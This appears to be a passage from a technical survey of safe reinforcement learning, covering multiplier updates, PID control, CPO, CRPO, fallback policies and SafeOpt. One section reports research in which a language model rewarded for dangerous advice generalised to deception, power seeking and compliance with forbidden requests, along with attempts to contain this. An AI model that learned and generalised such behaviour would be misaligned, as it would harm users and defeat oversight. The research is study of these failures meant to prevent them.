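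Nobody can sample from σ exactly, because the rescaling would require a sum over every possible answer. RePULSe therefore trains a second language model to approximate σ, and corrects for the remaining mismatch by giving more weight to answers that the second model produces too rarely. Each training step uses a batch of the policy's own answers for an ordinary reinforcement learning update, and a batch of the second model's answers for an update that makes the policy less likely to produce them. The second model also keeps learning, so it adapts as the policy changes.

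To train the policy on the batch of bad answers, Zhao and colleagues first tried rewarding each answer relative to the batch average. This raised the probability of bad answers that were better than average, and the policy soon learned to produce them. The final method instead lowers the probability of every answer in the batch in proportion to its weight.

In a small experiment, a model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or word fragments), so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Ordinary methods reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress, while RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level with almost the same average reward.

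Larger experiments used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters and 20,000 prompts, some of them harmful. RePULSe's second model needs its own samples, so when every method was given the same total number of samples, RePULSe made half as many policy updates. It still achieved a better trade-off between average return and the rate of bad outputs. An automated attack also appeared to succeed less often against it, though this was a small test of 10 harmful prompts.

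RePULSe's advantage depended on training for long enough. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe fell far behind ordinary methods that had made twice as many updates. The experiments also defined a bad output as one that scored low on the same reward model that guided training, so harmful outputs that this model doesn't score low would remain. Zhao and colleagues expect bad outputs to be harder to find when the starting model already behaves well, because the second model then has few of them to learn from.

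Similar samplers can measure how often a fixed model misbehaves. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If an answer is 1,000 times more likely under the altered model, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter the model's weights instead. Their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion. These events were appearances of particular tokens, not real accidents.

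### When training on unsafe samples spreads the behaviour

RePULSe uses unsafe samples only to make them less likely. If training rewards such samples, because the reward model is faulty or the model can pass a task by cheating, the model may learn other bad behaviour too. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, studied an extreme case by using reinforcement learning to reward a language model for dangerous answers to questions about money, medicine and extreme sports. Without any countermeasure, the rate of bad behaviour rose almost to its maximum, both on new questions of the same kind and on tests of deception, power seeking and compliance with forbidden requests.

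The researchers compared two ways of confining the behaviour to training. The simpler one, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training telling the model that it is an assistant that gives dangerous advice, and removes the instruction afterwards. This is meant to tie the behaviour to the instruction so that it does not become general. The new method uses an invented token with no prior meaning. Before the unsafe training, the model is trained on about 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a "quarantine" context marked by the invented token. That token is then included in the instructions throughout the unsafe training and removed afterwards.

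When dangerous advice was the only task, the new method's best version kept bad behaviour close to zero in every training run once the token was removed, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. Inoculation prompting did better when the model also earned reward for following detailed formatting instructions. Both methods let the model keep its new formatting skill, but adding formatting instructions to the test questions brought back some of the bad behaviour under the new method and had little effect under inoculation prompting.

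Related experiments used supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate written examples of risky advice. There, the new method reduced the rate of risky advice from 49% to 21%, and of other misconduct from 41% to 17%. But telling the model in ordinary English that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rates to 51% and 37%, even without the invented token. After reinforcement learning, even an instruction that negated the quarantine context often brought the behaviour back. The method also worked inconsistently in a smaller model and only partly in a larger one. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that it is not ready to be an essential part of a developer's safety measures. They also knew exactly which training stage contained the unsafe data, which a developer with a faulty reward model might not know.

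### Choosing where the unsafe samples come from

If an unsafe action does damage as soon as it happens, examples of it should come from imagination or simulation. They can also come from attempts that an overseer blocks, but only if the environment is slow enough for the overseer to react. Saunders and colleagues consider accurate simulation of people infeasible for many tasks, and tasks that involve people are the most safety-critical. A robot that works around people will therefore probably still need an overseer after training in simulation.

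Deliberate sampling suits text that goes only to a scoring program, if the developer checks that training has made the unsafe samples less likely. The second model also needs protection, because Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable one could cause serious harm if somebody stole or released it.

If an agent has access to real systems, a sampler that makes rare file deletions common should run only on disposable copies with no connection to the originals.

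## Adjusting the safety weight during training

A developer who wants to keep the coffee robot's harm within a limit could train it many times, with a different weight on harm each time, and keep the best result. Most constrained methods avoid this repeated training by adjusting the weight while the robot learns. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this weight, called a multiplier, as a learned price of breaking the limit. The multiplier rises when the robot causes too much harm and can fall once the robot has become cautious.

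### The primal-dual update

The standard procedure repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy on r − λc, using the current multiplier λ.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost J.
3. Set λ to max(0, λ + β(J − d)), where d is the cost limit and β is a step size.

Researchers call this a primal-dual method because step 1 works on the original (primal) problem of finding a good policy, while step 3 works on the dual problem of finding the right weight. A negative λ would reward harm, so the maximum in step 3 keeps λ at zero or above.

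Take the three policies from earlier: A (reward 2, cost 0), B (reward 5, cost 2) and C (reward 10, cost 4). Let the limit be 2, β be 0.5 and λ start at 0.5, and assume that step 1 always finds the policy with the highest weighted score.

| Round | λ | Best policy | Cost J | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | C | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | C | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | A | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | C | 4 | 2.5 |
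| 5 | 2.5 | A | 0 | 1.5 |

From round 2 on, C and A alternate. They average a cost of 2 and a reward of 6, like the coin-tossing mixture, so their average cost meets the limit. But every second policy has twice the permitted cost. B never runs, because no weight makes it the best of the three. A trainer who stops after round 4 gets C, and one who stops after round 5 gets A.

A smaller step size does not solve this problem. With β = 0.04, the robot runs C for 19 rounds before λ passes 2, and still runs it every second round after that. Yet the proofs that such methods converge assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that many policies may therefore break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

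### Why the cost oscillates, and how a controller damps it

A neural network usually changes its probabilities gradually rather than switching from C to A in one round. Suppose the robot uses the earlier mixture, running C with probability p and A otherwise, so its average cost is 4p. The weighted score, 2 + 8p − 4λp, then changes with p at a rate of 8 − 4λ. In each round, the trainer measures the cost, updates λ with β = 0.5, and then changes p by 0.05 times that rate. Training starts at p = 0.75 and λ = 2, the matching weight for this limit.

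| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, plain update | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| New λ, plain update | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Cost, with proportional term | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Under the plain update, λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit of 2, so it is highest just as the cost gets back to the limit. The penalty is then too strong, and the cost drops to 1 before λ comes back down. The cost keeps cycling between about 1 and 3, even though λ started at exactly the right value.

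Stooke and colleagues observed the same lag, a quarter of a cycle between cost and multiplier, when they trained a simulated four-legged robot. Control engineers would call the plain update integral control, because λ depends on the sum of past errors. Stooke and colleagues replaced it with a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which also takes account of the present error and the trend:

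λ = max(0, K_P(J − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J − J_prev)).

Here I is the running sum of J − d, which the method keeps at or above zero, and J_prev is the cost in the previous round. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. If K_P and K_D are zero, this is the plain update with β = K_I.

The proportional term, K_P(J − d), raises λ at once when the cost is too high and lowers it as the excess shrinks. The last row of the table uses K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.5, with the integral part starting at 2. After the first round λ jumps to 3.5, which brings the cost below the limit in one step, and the cost then settles at 2. The derivative term responds to a rising cost even when the cost is under the limit. It ignores falling costs, so it doesn't hold back improvement.

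Stooke and colleagues tested the controller in Safety Gym using PPO, a common algorithm that keeps each policy update small. With the plain update, costs oscillated or overshot in most environments. They tried a range of settings in four environments, and in all four, adding a proportional term reduced the total excess cost over training when K_I was below 0.1. In a test on the four-legged robot, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. A fast plain update also removed the oscillation in cost, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

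The right gains also depend on the scale of the rewards. If a developer multiplies every reward by 10, the safety weight must be 10 times as large to have the same effect, and a controller with the old gains takes longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost part of each policy update so that reward and cost had equal influence at λ = 1. Learning then went almost identically whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

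Later results for PID control are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, the mean cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without it, but the worst 1% of rollouts cost at least 83 with PID and 64 without it. When *LOCU* (2026) applied PID to several limits at once, only a narrow range of gains kept the costs fairly steady. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, also found that PID multipliers still oscillate. They replaced PID with active disturbance rejection control, which estimates disturbances and counteracts them, and this reduced violations by up to 74%.

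### A smoother multiplier that acts early

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute part of the difficulty to the dual problem. For a policy with a fixed cost J and a cost limit d, the best multiplier λ is the value between zero and some ceiling that minimises λ(d − J). That value is zero if the cost is below the limit and the ceiling if it is above, however small the difference. Adding λ²/(2k) to the expression changes the best multiplier to k(J − d), which grows smoothly with the excess, but the penalty still starts only after the policy has broken the limit.

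To start earlier, Yu and colleagues use a second average of the cost, m, alongside J. This average gives each rollout a weight proportional to e^((R − λC)/τ), where R and C are the rollout's reward and cost, and τ controls how uneven the weights are. Rollouts that still look good after the penalty therefore count most. The multiplier is the solution of

λ = k( J + m(λ) − d ),

or the nearer end of the permitted range if the solution lies outside it. Suppose the limit is 25, k is 0.1 and every rollout costs 20. Both averages are then 20, so λ is 1.5 although the policy is within the limit. A short numerical search finds λ for each batch of rollouts. The method needs no step size for the multiplier, but somebody still has to choose k, τ and the ceiling.

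On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit, the method broke the limit in 6.7% of logged training updates, compared with 38.7% under the plain update. On a two-legged robot, the figures were 13.0% and 41.7%. The method earned about the same reward as the plain update on Ant and slightly more on the two-legged robot. Starting the penalty early explains only part of the gain, since a variant with a fixed early start still broke the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant. On a swimming robot, the full method broke the limit in 27.1% of updates. Yu and colleagues made these comparisons during training, against the plain update rather than PID, and their convergence proof doesn't cover neural networks.

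### Limiting each policy update

A multiplier usually reacts to costs that the robot has already incurred. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) instead predicts the cost of a new policy before running it. The method, CPO, uses the current rollouts to estimate how much each action raises or lowers the expected reward and cost. It then picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost within the limit and differ from the old policy by at most δ. CPO measures this difference as average KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In the example with the adjustable p, where such predictions are exact, CPO would raise p until the cost reached 2.

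In general the predictions are inexact, because they rely on states that the old policy visited and the new policy may go elsewhere. Achiam and colleagues prove that if CPO solves the update exactly, the new policy satisfies

J_c(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which following the new policy for one action changes the expected cost. The possible excess shrinks with the square root of δ, but the bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy's discounted total can exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing.

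The practical version approximates the exact update, checks the result against sampled data and shortens the step if necessary. If no permitted update meets the cost condition, it takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin by including in the cost a predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its method, CPO, on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept unsafe behavior close to the allowed limit for most of training, while a primal-dual method often corrected too much or too little. In one task, the primal-dual method stayed roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, around the 350th update. Unsafe behavior then increased faster than the method's safety weight, called the multiplier, could adjust.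 Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit but could substantially reduce its reward.

Later comparisons were less favourable to CPO. Stooke and colleagues note that simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better in Safety Gym. In the car task in *Saute RL*, CPO had a mean cost of 16.8 during training, not far below the 19.9 for a learner with no cost limit. Methods that aim to keep every executed policy within the limit need stronger assumptions.

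### Switching between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) does not use a multiplier that carries over from round to round. Its algorithm measures every cost and compares it with the limit d plus a small tolerance η. If all the costs are within this threshold, the next update increases reward. If any cost exceeds it, the next update reduces that cost and ignores reward. CRPO can therefore return to improving reward immediately once the costs are back within the threshold, whereas a large multiplier takes time to shrink after the cost has returned to the limit.

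In the example with the adjustable p, suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and each update changes p by 0.05. Once p reaches 0.5, the cost alternates between 2.0 and 2.2. Half the policies still exceed the limit of 2, but only by 10%, whereas C exceeds it by 100%.

When training ends, CRPO picks a policy at random from those that passed the cost test. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on this policy's expected loss of reward and expected excess cost that shrink as 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. Halving these bounds therefore takes four times as many updates. For a comparable primal-dual method, they cite a bound on violations that shrinks as 1/T^¼, so halving it takes 16 times as many. Neural networks add an approximation error that shrinks as the network gets wider. The guarantee covers the policy that CRPO returns, but training can start from an unsafe policy and cross the limit repeatedly.

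In small experiments on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging a two-link arm, CRPO followed the limits almost exactly. It got below them faster than a primal-dual method, even though Xu and colleagues had tuned that method's step size.

### Automatic updates compared with fixed weights

Most of these experiments compare one algorithm with another, so they don't show how close any of them comes to the best possible trade-off. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimated that trade-off by training policies at 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of four navigation tasks and four running tasks with speed limits. From the curves they found λ*, the fixed weight that should bring the cost to a given limit. They compared λ* with plain and PID updates at two limits per task. With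 10 random seeds for every setting, the study took 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.

The table counts results over the 16 combinations of task and limit, using costs and rewards averaged over the seeds.

| Method | Mean cost above the limit | Highest reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ* | 7 | 2 |
| Plain update | 4 | 7 |
| PID update | 7 | 6 |

In the remaining case, no method stayed within the limit. Spoor and colleagues estimated λ* from smoothed curves, so its poor results do not show that automatic updates beat the true optimum. In one task with a limit of 25, the fixed weight produced a cost of only 4.8. Fixed weights are also hard to set where the Pareto front is nearly straight, because one weight then matches many different costs, as in the three-policy example. The front was nearly straight in one navigation task.

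A tighter limit reduced reward more in some tasks than in others. In one navigation task, reward fell steeply when the permitted cost dropped below about 20, but allowing more than 20 added little reward. The best update method also changed with the limit, sometimes within the same task. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing every method at several limits.

The study is weak evidence against PID control in general because it tested only one setting, with no derivative term and a proportional gain of 0.0001. Stooke and colleagues had mostly used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, although gains may not be directly comparable between implementations. The costs also come from the last 5% of training, so they leave out harm done earlier. Even at the end, the average cost can be within the limit while some runs exceed it. On a hopping robot with a limit of 25, the plain update had a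 mean cost of 24.5 and a standard deviation of 6.2, so several of the 10 runs probably finished above the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

### Signs of trouble

A trainer can spot most of these failures by plotting cost, reward and the multiplier together. If the cost swings above and below the limit and the multiplier follows a quarter of a cycle later, the multiplier is reacting too late, and a proportional term may help. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends a multiplier step size much smaller than the policy's, because a larger one could sharply reduce performance. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) adds that too large a proportional gain can itself cause oscillation, and too large a derivative gain makes the multiplier oversensitive to noise. Trainers need to plot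 the multiplier as well as the cost because the fast plain update in Stooke and colleagues' experiments kept the cost steady while the multiplier swung wildly.

A multiplier that stays at zero is harmless if the policy really is within the limit. It can also mean the cost function is missing some harm, so the trainer should review a sample of rollouts. If the measured cost is above the limit and the multiplier has barely moved from zero, the step size is too small.

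Most implementations give the multiplier a ceiling, such as 100 in Spoor and colleagues' study and 10 in Yu and colleagues'. A multiplier may stay at its ceiling because no policy the learner can reach meets the limit, or because it has accumulated too much past error. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the integral term grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe. In the three-policy example with β = 0.5, 50 rounds of C would add 50 to λ, and removing it would take 50 rounds of A. The paper replaces the sum of past errors with a weighted average that gives older errors progressively less weight.

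The ceiling has to suit the task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and sets the ceiling at the largest value up to which the average reward stays above 75% of its level without a penalty. This gave ceilings between 1 and 30 in five environments.

When the reward collapses and the cost is far below the limit, the multiplier is probably too high. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning library, warns that a large starting value or step size can cause low reward. The margin for error can be small. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a fixed penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, while with a weight of 5 the robot avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward. A large multiplier can also make the policy updates too large, so Stooke and colleagues divide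 the combined score by 1 + λ. The automatic update will lower the multiplier once the cost is below the limit, but a robot that has stopped moving earns little reward to learn from, so the trainer may have to go back to an earlier version of the policy and restart with a lower ceiling on the multiplier.

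## Keeping every executed policy within the limit

Methods that adjust a safety weight mostly react to harm that has already happened. To avoid running any policy that breaks the limit, a learner has to estimate a policy's harm before running it, using data from other policies. The data never determine the harm exactly, but they rule out some values, and the learner can plan for the worst value that remains. While it collects data, it also needs a safe policy to run, usually one that people already know to be strictly safe, such as a slow detour for the coffee robot.

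### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Suppose the coffee robot's world has only a few states and actions. For each action in each state, the learner counts the attempts, N, and records the average reward and average cost. The true averages probably lie within about √(Z/N) of the recorded ones, where Z grows slowly with the required confidence. This margin of error halves when N quadruples. The learner adds the margin to both averages, so its reward estimates are optimistic and its cost estimates are pessimistic.

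Optimism about reward makes the robot explore. A corridor it has rarely used gets a high reward estimate, so policies that use the corridor score well. If the estimate is too high, trying the corridor corrects it, and the robot loses only some reward. If a cost estimate is too low, the robot could hit someone before the estimate is corrected, so the learner estimates costs on the high side. If it were pessimistic about reward as well, the robot would keep to routes it already knows.

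An action can also be harmless in itself but lead to a dangerous state. The learner therefore calculates the highest expected cost the policy could have under any transition probabilities that fit its data. With high probability, this value, U, is an upper bound on the policy's true expected cost.

### The fallback probability

Let τ be the cost limit (the d of the constrained problem) and γ the expected cost of the known safe policy (not a discount factor here). The learner has found a promising candidate policy, but its upper bound U is above τ. Before the rollout, it draws at random, running the safe policy with probability ψ and the candidate otherwise. The expected cost is then at most

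(1 − ψ)U + ψγ.

Setting this equal to τ and solving for ψ gives

ψ = (U − τ)/(U − γ).

With U = 30, τ = 25 and γ = 10, ψ is 5/20, or 0.25. As a check, 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10 = 25. If U is at or below the limit, the learner needs no fallback. If there are several costs, the learner calculates ψ for each and uses the largest.

U starts at the largest possible cost, which is 100 for a rollout of 100 steps that each cost at most 1. As data accumulate, U falls towards the candidate's true cost. The table shows ψ for a limit of 25 and three safe policies.

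| Upper bound U | Safe policy costs 10 | Safe policy costs 20 | Safe policy costs 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 26 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A safe policy that costs 24 is a poor fallback, because each run of it makes up for very little possible excess.

Li and colleagues use this rule in their algorithms for several performance objectives. Their candidate is a policy that would meet the limit if costs were as low as the data allow. If no such policy exists, the learner runs the safe policy with certainty. They prove that the sum of ψ over T rollouts grows no faster than about √T, so the average share of fallback runs shrinks as 1/√T. The bound also contains the square of the largest possible cost divided by τ − γ. With a largest cost of 100 and a limit of 25, this factor is about 44 if the safe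 policy costs 10 and 400 if it costs 20. Because the second factor is nine times as large, guaranteeing the same average share of fallback runs takes 81 times as many rollouts, at least in the worst case that the theory covers.

The guarantee holds only if the random draw counts as part of the policy. Suppose the candidate with U = 30 has a true cost of 28. The combination averages 0.75 × 28 + 0.25 × 10 = 23.5, which is within the limit, but three quarters of the rollouts come from the candidate, which exceeds the limit on its own. The coin-tossing mixture of policies A and C has the same weakness.

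### Zero violation with a single reward

An earlier algorithm, from *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), is stricter. It runs a new policy only if its pessimistic cost is within the limit. At first even the safe policy fails this test, because the margins of error are so wide. The learner therefore runs the safe policy repeatedly until its pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit, which is 17.5 for a cost of 10 and a limit of 25. By then, policies that differ slightly from the safe one also pass. Before each later rollout, the learner picks the passing policy with the highest optimistic reward.

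Liu and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with running the best policy within the limit from the start. In earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees, both regret and the total amount by which policies exceeded the limit could grow as √K over K rollouts. The new algorithm's regret also grows as √K, but with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ, it has no violation in any of the K rollouts.

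A small gap τ − γ slows learning in two ways. The margin of error shrinks only as 1/√N, where N is the number of rollouts, so certifying the safe policy takes about four times as many rollouts when τ − γ is half as large. The best policy within the limit may also fail the pessimistic test for a long time. The algorithm compensates by giving uncertain rewards a larger bonus, which grows as τ − γ shrinks. The regret bound is proportional to 1/(τ − γ) for large K.

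These bounds can be enormous even for tiny problems. The main factor in the bound on the number of safe-only rollouts is

H⁴S³A/(τ − γ)²

when τ − γ is at most 1, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With 10 steps, 10 states, 4 actions and a margin of 1, this is already 40 million, before constants and logarithms. The algorithm may need fewer rollouts than the bound allows, but the theory does not promise it.

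The learner doesn't have to know the safe policy's exact cost, because it can run the policy and measure it. In Li and colleagues' version of this step, the number of measuring rollouts is at most about

8(c_max/(τ − γ))² ln(4nT/δ),

where c_max is the largest possible cost and n is the number of different costs. For one cost with a maximum of 100, a million rollouts in total and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 6,500 rollouts if the margin is 15 and 58,000 if it is 5. All of these rollouts are safe, but the robot learns little about better policies from them.

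### When nobody knows a safe policy

If a strictly safe policy exists but nobody knows which one it is, the learner has to try policies that may break the limit. For this case, Liu and colleagues' second algorithm uses a multiplier and a stricter limit, τ − ε. The safety margin ε starts large and shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the rollout number. Early rollouts can still exceed the true limit, but later, more cautious rollouts offset the excess, and the total stays below a constant however long training lasts.

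That total allows safe rollouts to cancel unsafe ones. If the limit is 25, a hundred rollouts with an expected cost of 35 followed by two hundred with an expected cost of 20 have a total excess of zero. A strict count adds up only the excesses, which gives 1,000 here. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) proves a nearly constant bound on the strict count, also using a safety margin that shrinks during training. However, learning is slower, since the bound on regret grows as T^(5/6) instead of √T. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million rollouts is 100,000 instead of 1,000.

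Li and colleagues instead put the risk into an initial search phase, when the learner may break the limit while it looks for a strictly safe policy and estimates that policy's costs. The strict total is at most the largest possible cost times the length of the search. Every policy the learner runs afterwards is within the limit with high probability, in the same sense as before, with the random draw included. This suits a developer who can run the search in a simulator or with a person ready to take over.

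### SafeOpt and growing a safe set

A learner that only counts attempts learns nothing about actions it has never taken. A second family of methods assumes that similar choices have similar results, so a test at one speed also gives information about slightly higher speeds. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best known of these methods.

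SafeOpt tries one setting x at a time and receives a noisy measurement of an unknown function f(x), which must never fall below a threshold h. It starts with at least one setting known to be safe. In one application by Sui and colleagues, the settings were patterns of electrical stimulation for people with spinal cord injuries, and f measured how well a pattern worked. For tuning robots, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the method to handle several safety measures separate from performance.

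To predict results at untried settings, SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process. This statistical model takes a few noisy measurements and gives an estimate and a standard deviation at every other point. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and larger further away. A confidence interval extends a chosen number of standard deviations on each side of the estimate. Writing ℓ(x) for its lower end, a new setting x′ joins the safe set if some x already in the set satisfies

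ℓ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h.

Here L is the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which f can change.

Suppose the coffee robot must pass people at a distance of at least 30 cm, and this clearance changes by at most 100 cm for each metre per second of speed. If the clearance at 1.0 metres per second is at least 50 cm, every speed up to 1.2 is safe, because 50 − 100 × 0.2 = 30. The robot can now test 1.2. If the lower bound on the clearance there is 40 cm, it can go up to 1.3.

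At each step, SafeOpt considers safe settings that might be the best and safe settings where a good result would enlarge the safe set. It tests the one with the widest confidence interval. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting it tries is safe and it eventually comes close to the best setting it can reach safely, which may not be the best overall. If the robot wobbles dangerously between 1.5 and 1.7 metres per second but runs smoothly at 2.0, SafeOpt never reaches 2.0, and no other method could certify that speed from the same information.

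### Exploring a map

A robot can't jump directly to every state, so a safe state may be useless if every path to it is dangerous. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) extended SafeOpt to this setting with an algorithm called SafeMDP. The robot visits a new state only if the state is safe, can be reached from the current safe set, and has a safe path back. The algorithm assumes that the state each action leads to is known, so it only has to learn which states are safe.

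SafeMDP was tested on a simulated Mars rover, using real height data for an area of 120 by 70 metres. Slopes steeper than 30° could damage the rover, so the safety threshold was set at 25°. The area included a hill that the rover couldn't climb and a crater that it couldn't leave. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without an unsafe action. Without the requirement of a safe return, the rover soon got stuck. Without the safety requirement, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe action. A third version met both requirements but did not look for states that would enlarge the safe set, and it explored only a small part of the area.

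Turchetta and colleagues used much narrower confidence intervals than their theorem requires. They aimed for safety at each iteration separately, while the theorem covers the entire run. The theorem therefore did not guarantee the absence of unsafe actions they observed in their experiments.

### Whether the confidence bounds hold in practice

The original theory sets the width of the interval at √β standard deviations, with

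β = 2B + 300g log³(t/δ).

B is an upper bound on a norm of f, which measures how large and irregular the function is. The other quantity, g, describes how much t measurements could reveal about f. Even with g = 1, t = 10 and δ = 0.01, the interval would extend more than 300 standard deviations each way. With intervals this wide, the safe set would hardly grow.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) write in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants that they knew of had replaced the theoretical width with a rule of thumb, such as two, three or four standard deviations. This gives up the guarantee. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function, with different ways of setting the width.

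| Width of the confidence interval | Runs with a violation, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Newer valid bound, correct norm | 0 |
| Newer valid bound, norm set too low | 1,338 |

The newer bound is narrow enough to use, but it still requires the norm of f. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a numerical limit on this norm from realistic knowledge about a practical problem. A guess that is far too high may make the intervals so wide that exploration stops. They acknowledge that rules of thumb have worked in applications, but object that a method for problems where no failure is acceptable can't rely on a width that the engineer has to find by trial and error.

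Their alternative, LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety test. If a measurement at x gives y, and the measurement error is never larger than E, then x′ is safe when

y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h.

In the clearance example, if the measured clearance is 50 cm with an error of up to 5 cm, speeds up to 0.15 metres per second higher are also safe. As long as L and E are correct, this guarantee is certain rather than just highly probable. The Gaussian process is now used only to choose which safe setting to try next, so a poor model can slow learning but can't cause a violation. Fiedler and colleagues do not prove that LoSBO explores well. They suspect that it can explore poorly in unusual cases, although they didn't see this in their experiments.

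An engineer can probably judge a maximum rate of change more easily than an abstract norm. But somebody has to know L in advance, because estimating it requires measurements that must also be safe. Some hazards, such as the porcelain cup that falls the instant a gripper opens, have no useful L, because an L large enough to cover such a sudden change would prevent the safe set from growing.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) drops the assumptions about the safety function altogether. Its method, SAFE-BOCP, instead keeps the rate of violations at a level the user chooses, which can be low but not zero. The method therefore suits failures that are tolerable if they are rare.

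### Cutting the computation

Gaussian processes also become slow as data accumulate. The usual computation time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long to process. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements taken within a distance b of each state. The robot's map has a fixed number of cells, and a new measurement changes only the running totals for nearby cells, so each update takes the same time however much data the robot already has.

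The part of this average's error bound that is due to noise shrinks as measurements accumulate. The other part, Lb, stays, because the average includes neighbouring cells whose true values may differ. As in SafeMDP, the learner visits only states that it has certified as safe and can both reach and return from. Once it has reduced the uncertainty enough, it stops expanding the safe set and maximises reward within it.

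On a 40-by-40 grid of Mars terrain, the new method, CoLSAFE-MDP, explored in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while an earlier method that used Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. The final policy's mean reward was 0.98 with CoLSAFE-MDP and 0.57 with the earlier method. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified safe states against 674, but the grid they describe has only 1,600 cells, so the larger figure can't be a count of distinct cells. The comparison favoured CoLSAFE-MDP in one respect, because the earlier method ran with a rule that stops the expansion of the safe set early.

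Saving computation this way requires more steps in the environment, which may be a bad exchange for a real robot because every step takes time and carries some risk. The guarantee also depends on the value of L, which Murali and colleagues set to 0.08 for both the Mars terrain and a randomly generated test grid. The guarantee applies only if the slope changes that slowly from cell to cell.

### What "safe" means in each guarantee

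These methods all promise safety during training, but they protect different things.

| Method | What stays within the limit | Probability | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback probability (Li and colleagues) | Expected cost, averaged over the random draw | 1 − δ | A strictly safe policy |
| Pessimistic test (Liu and colleagues) | Expected cost of each policy | 1 − δ | A strictly safe policy |
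| SafeOpt (Sui and colleagues) | True value of f at each setting tried | 1 − δ | Safe settings, L, a limit on the norm, a noise bound |
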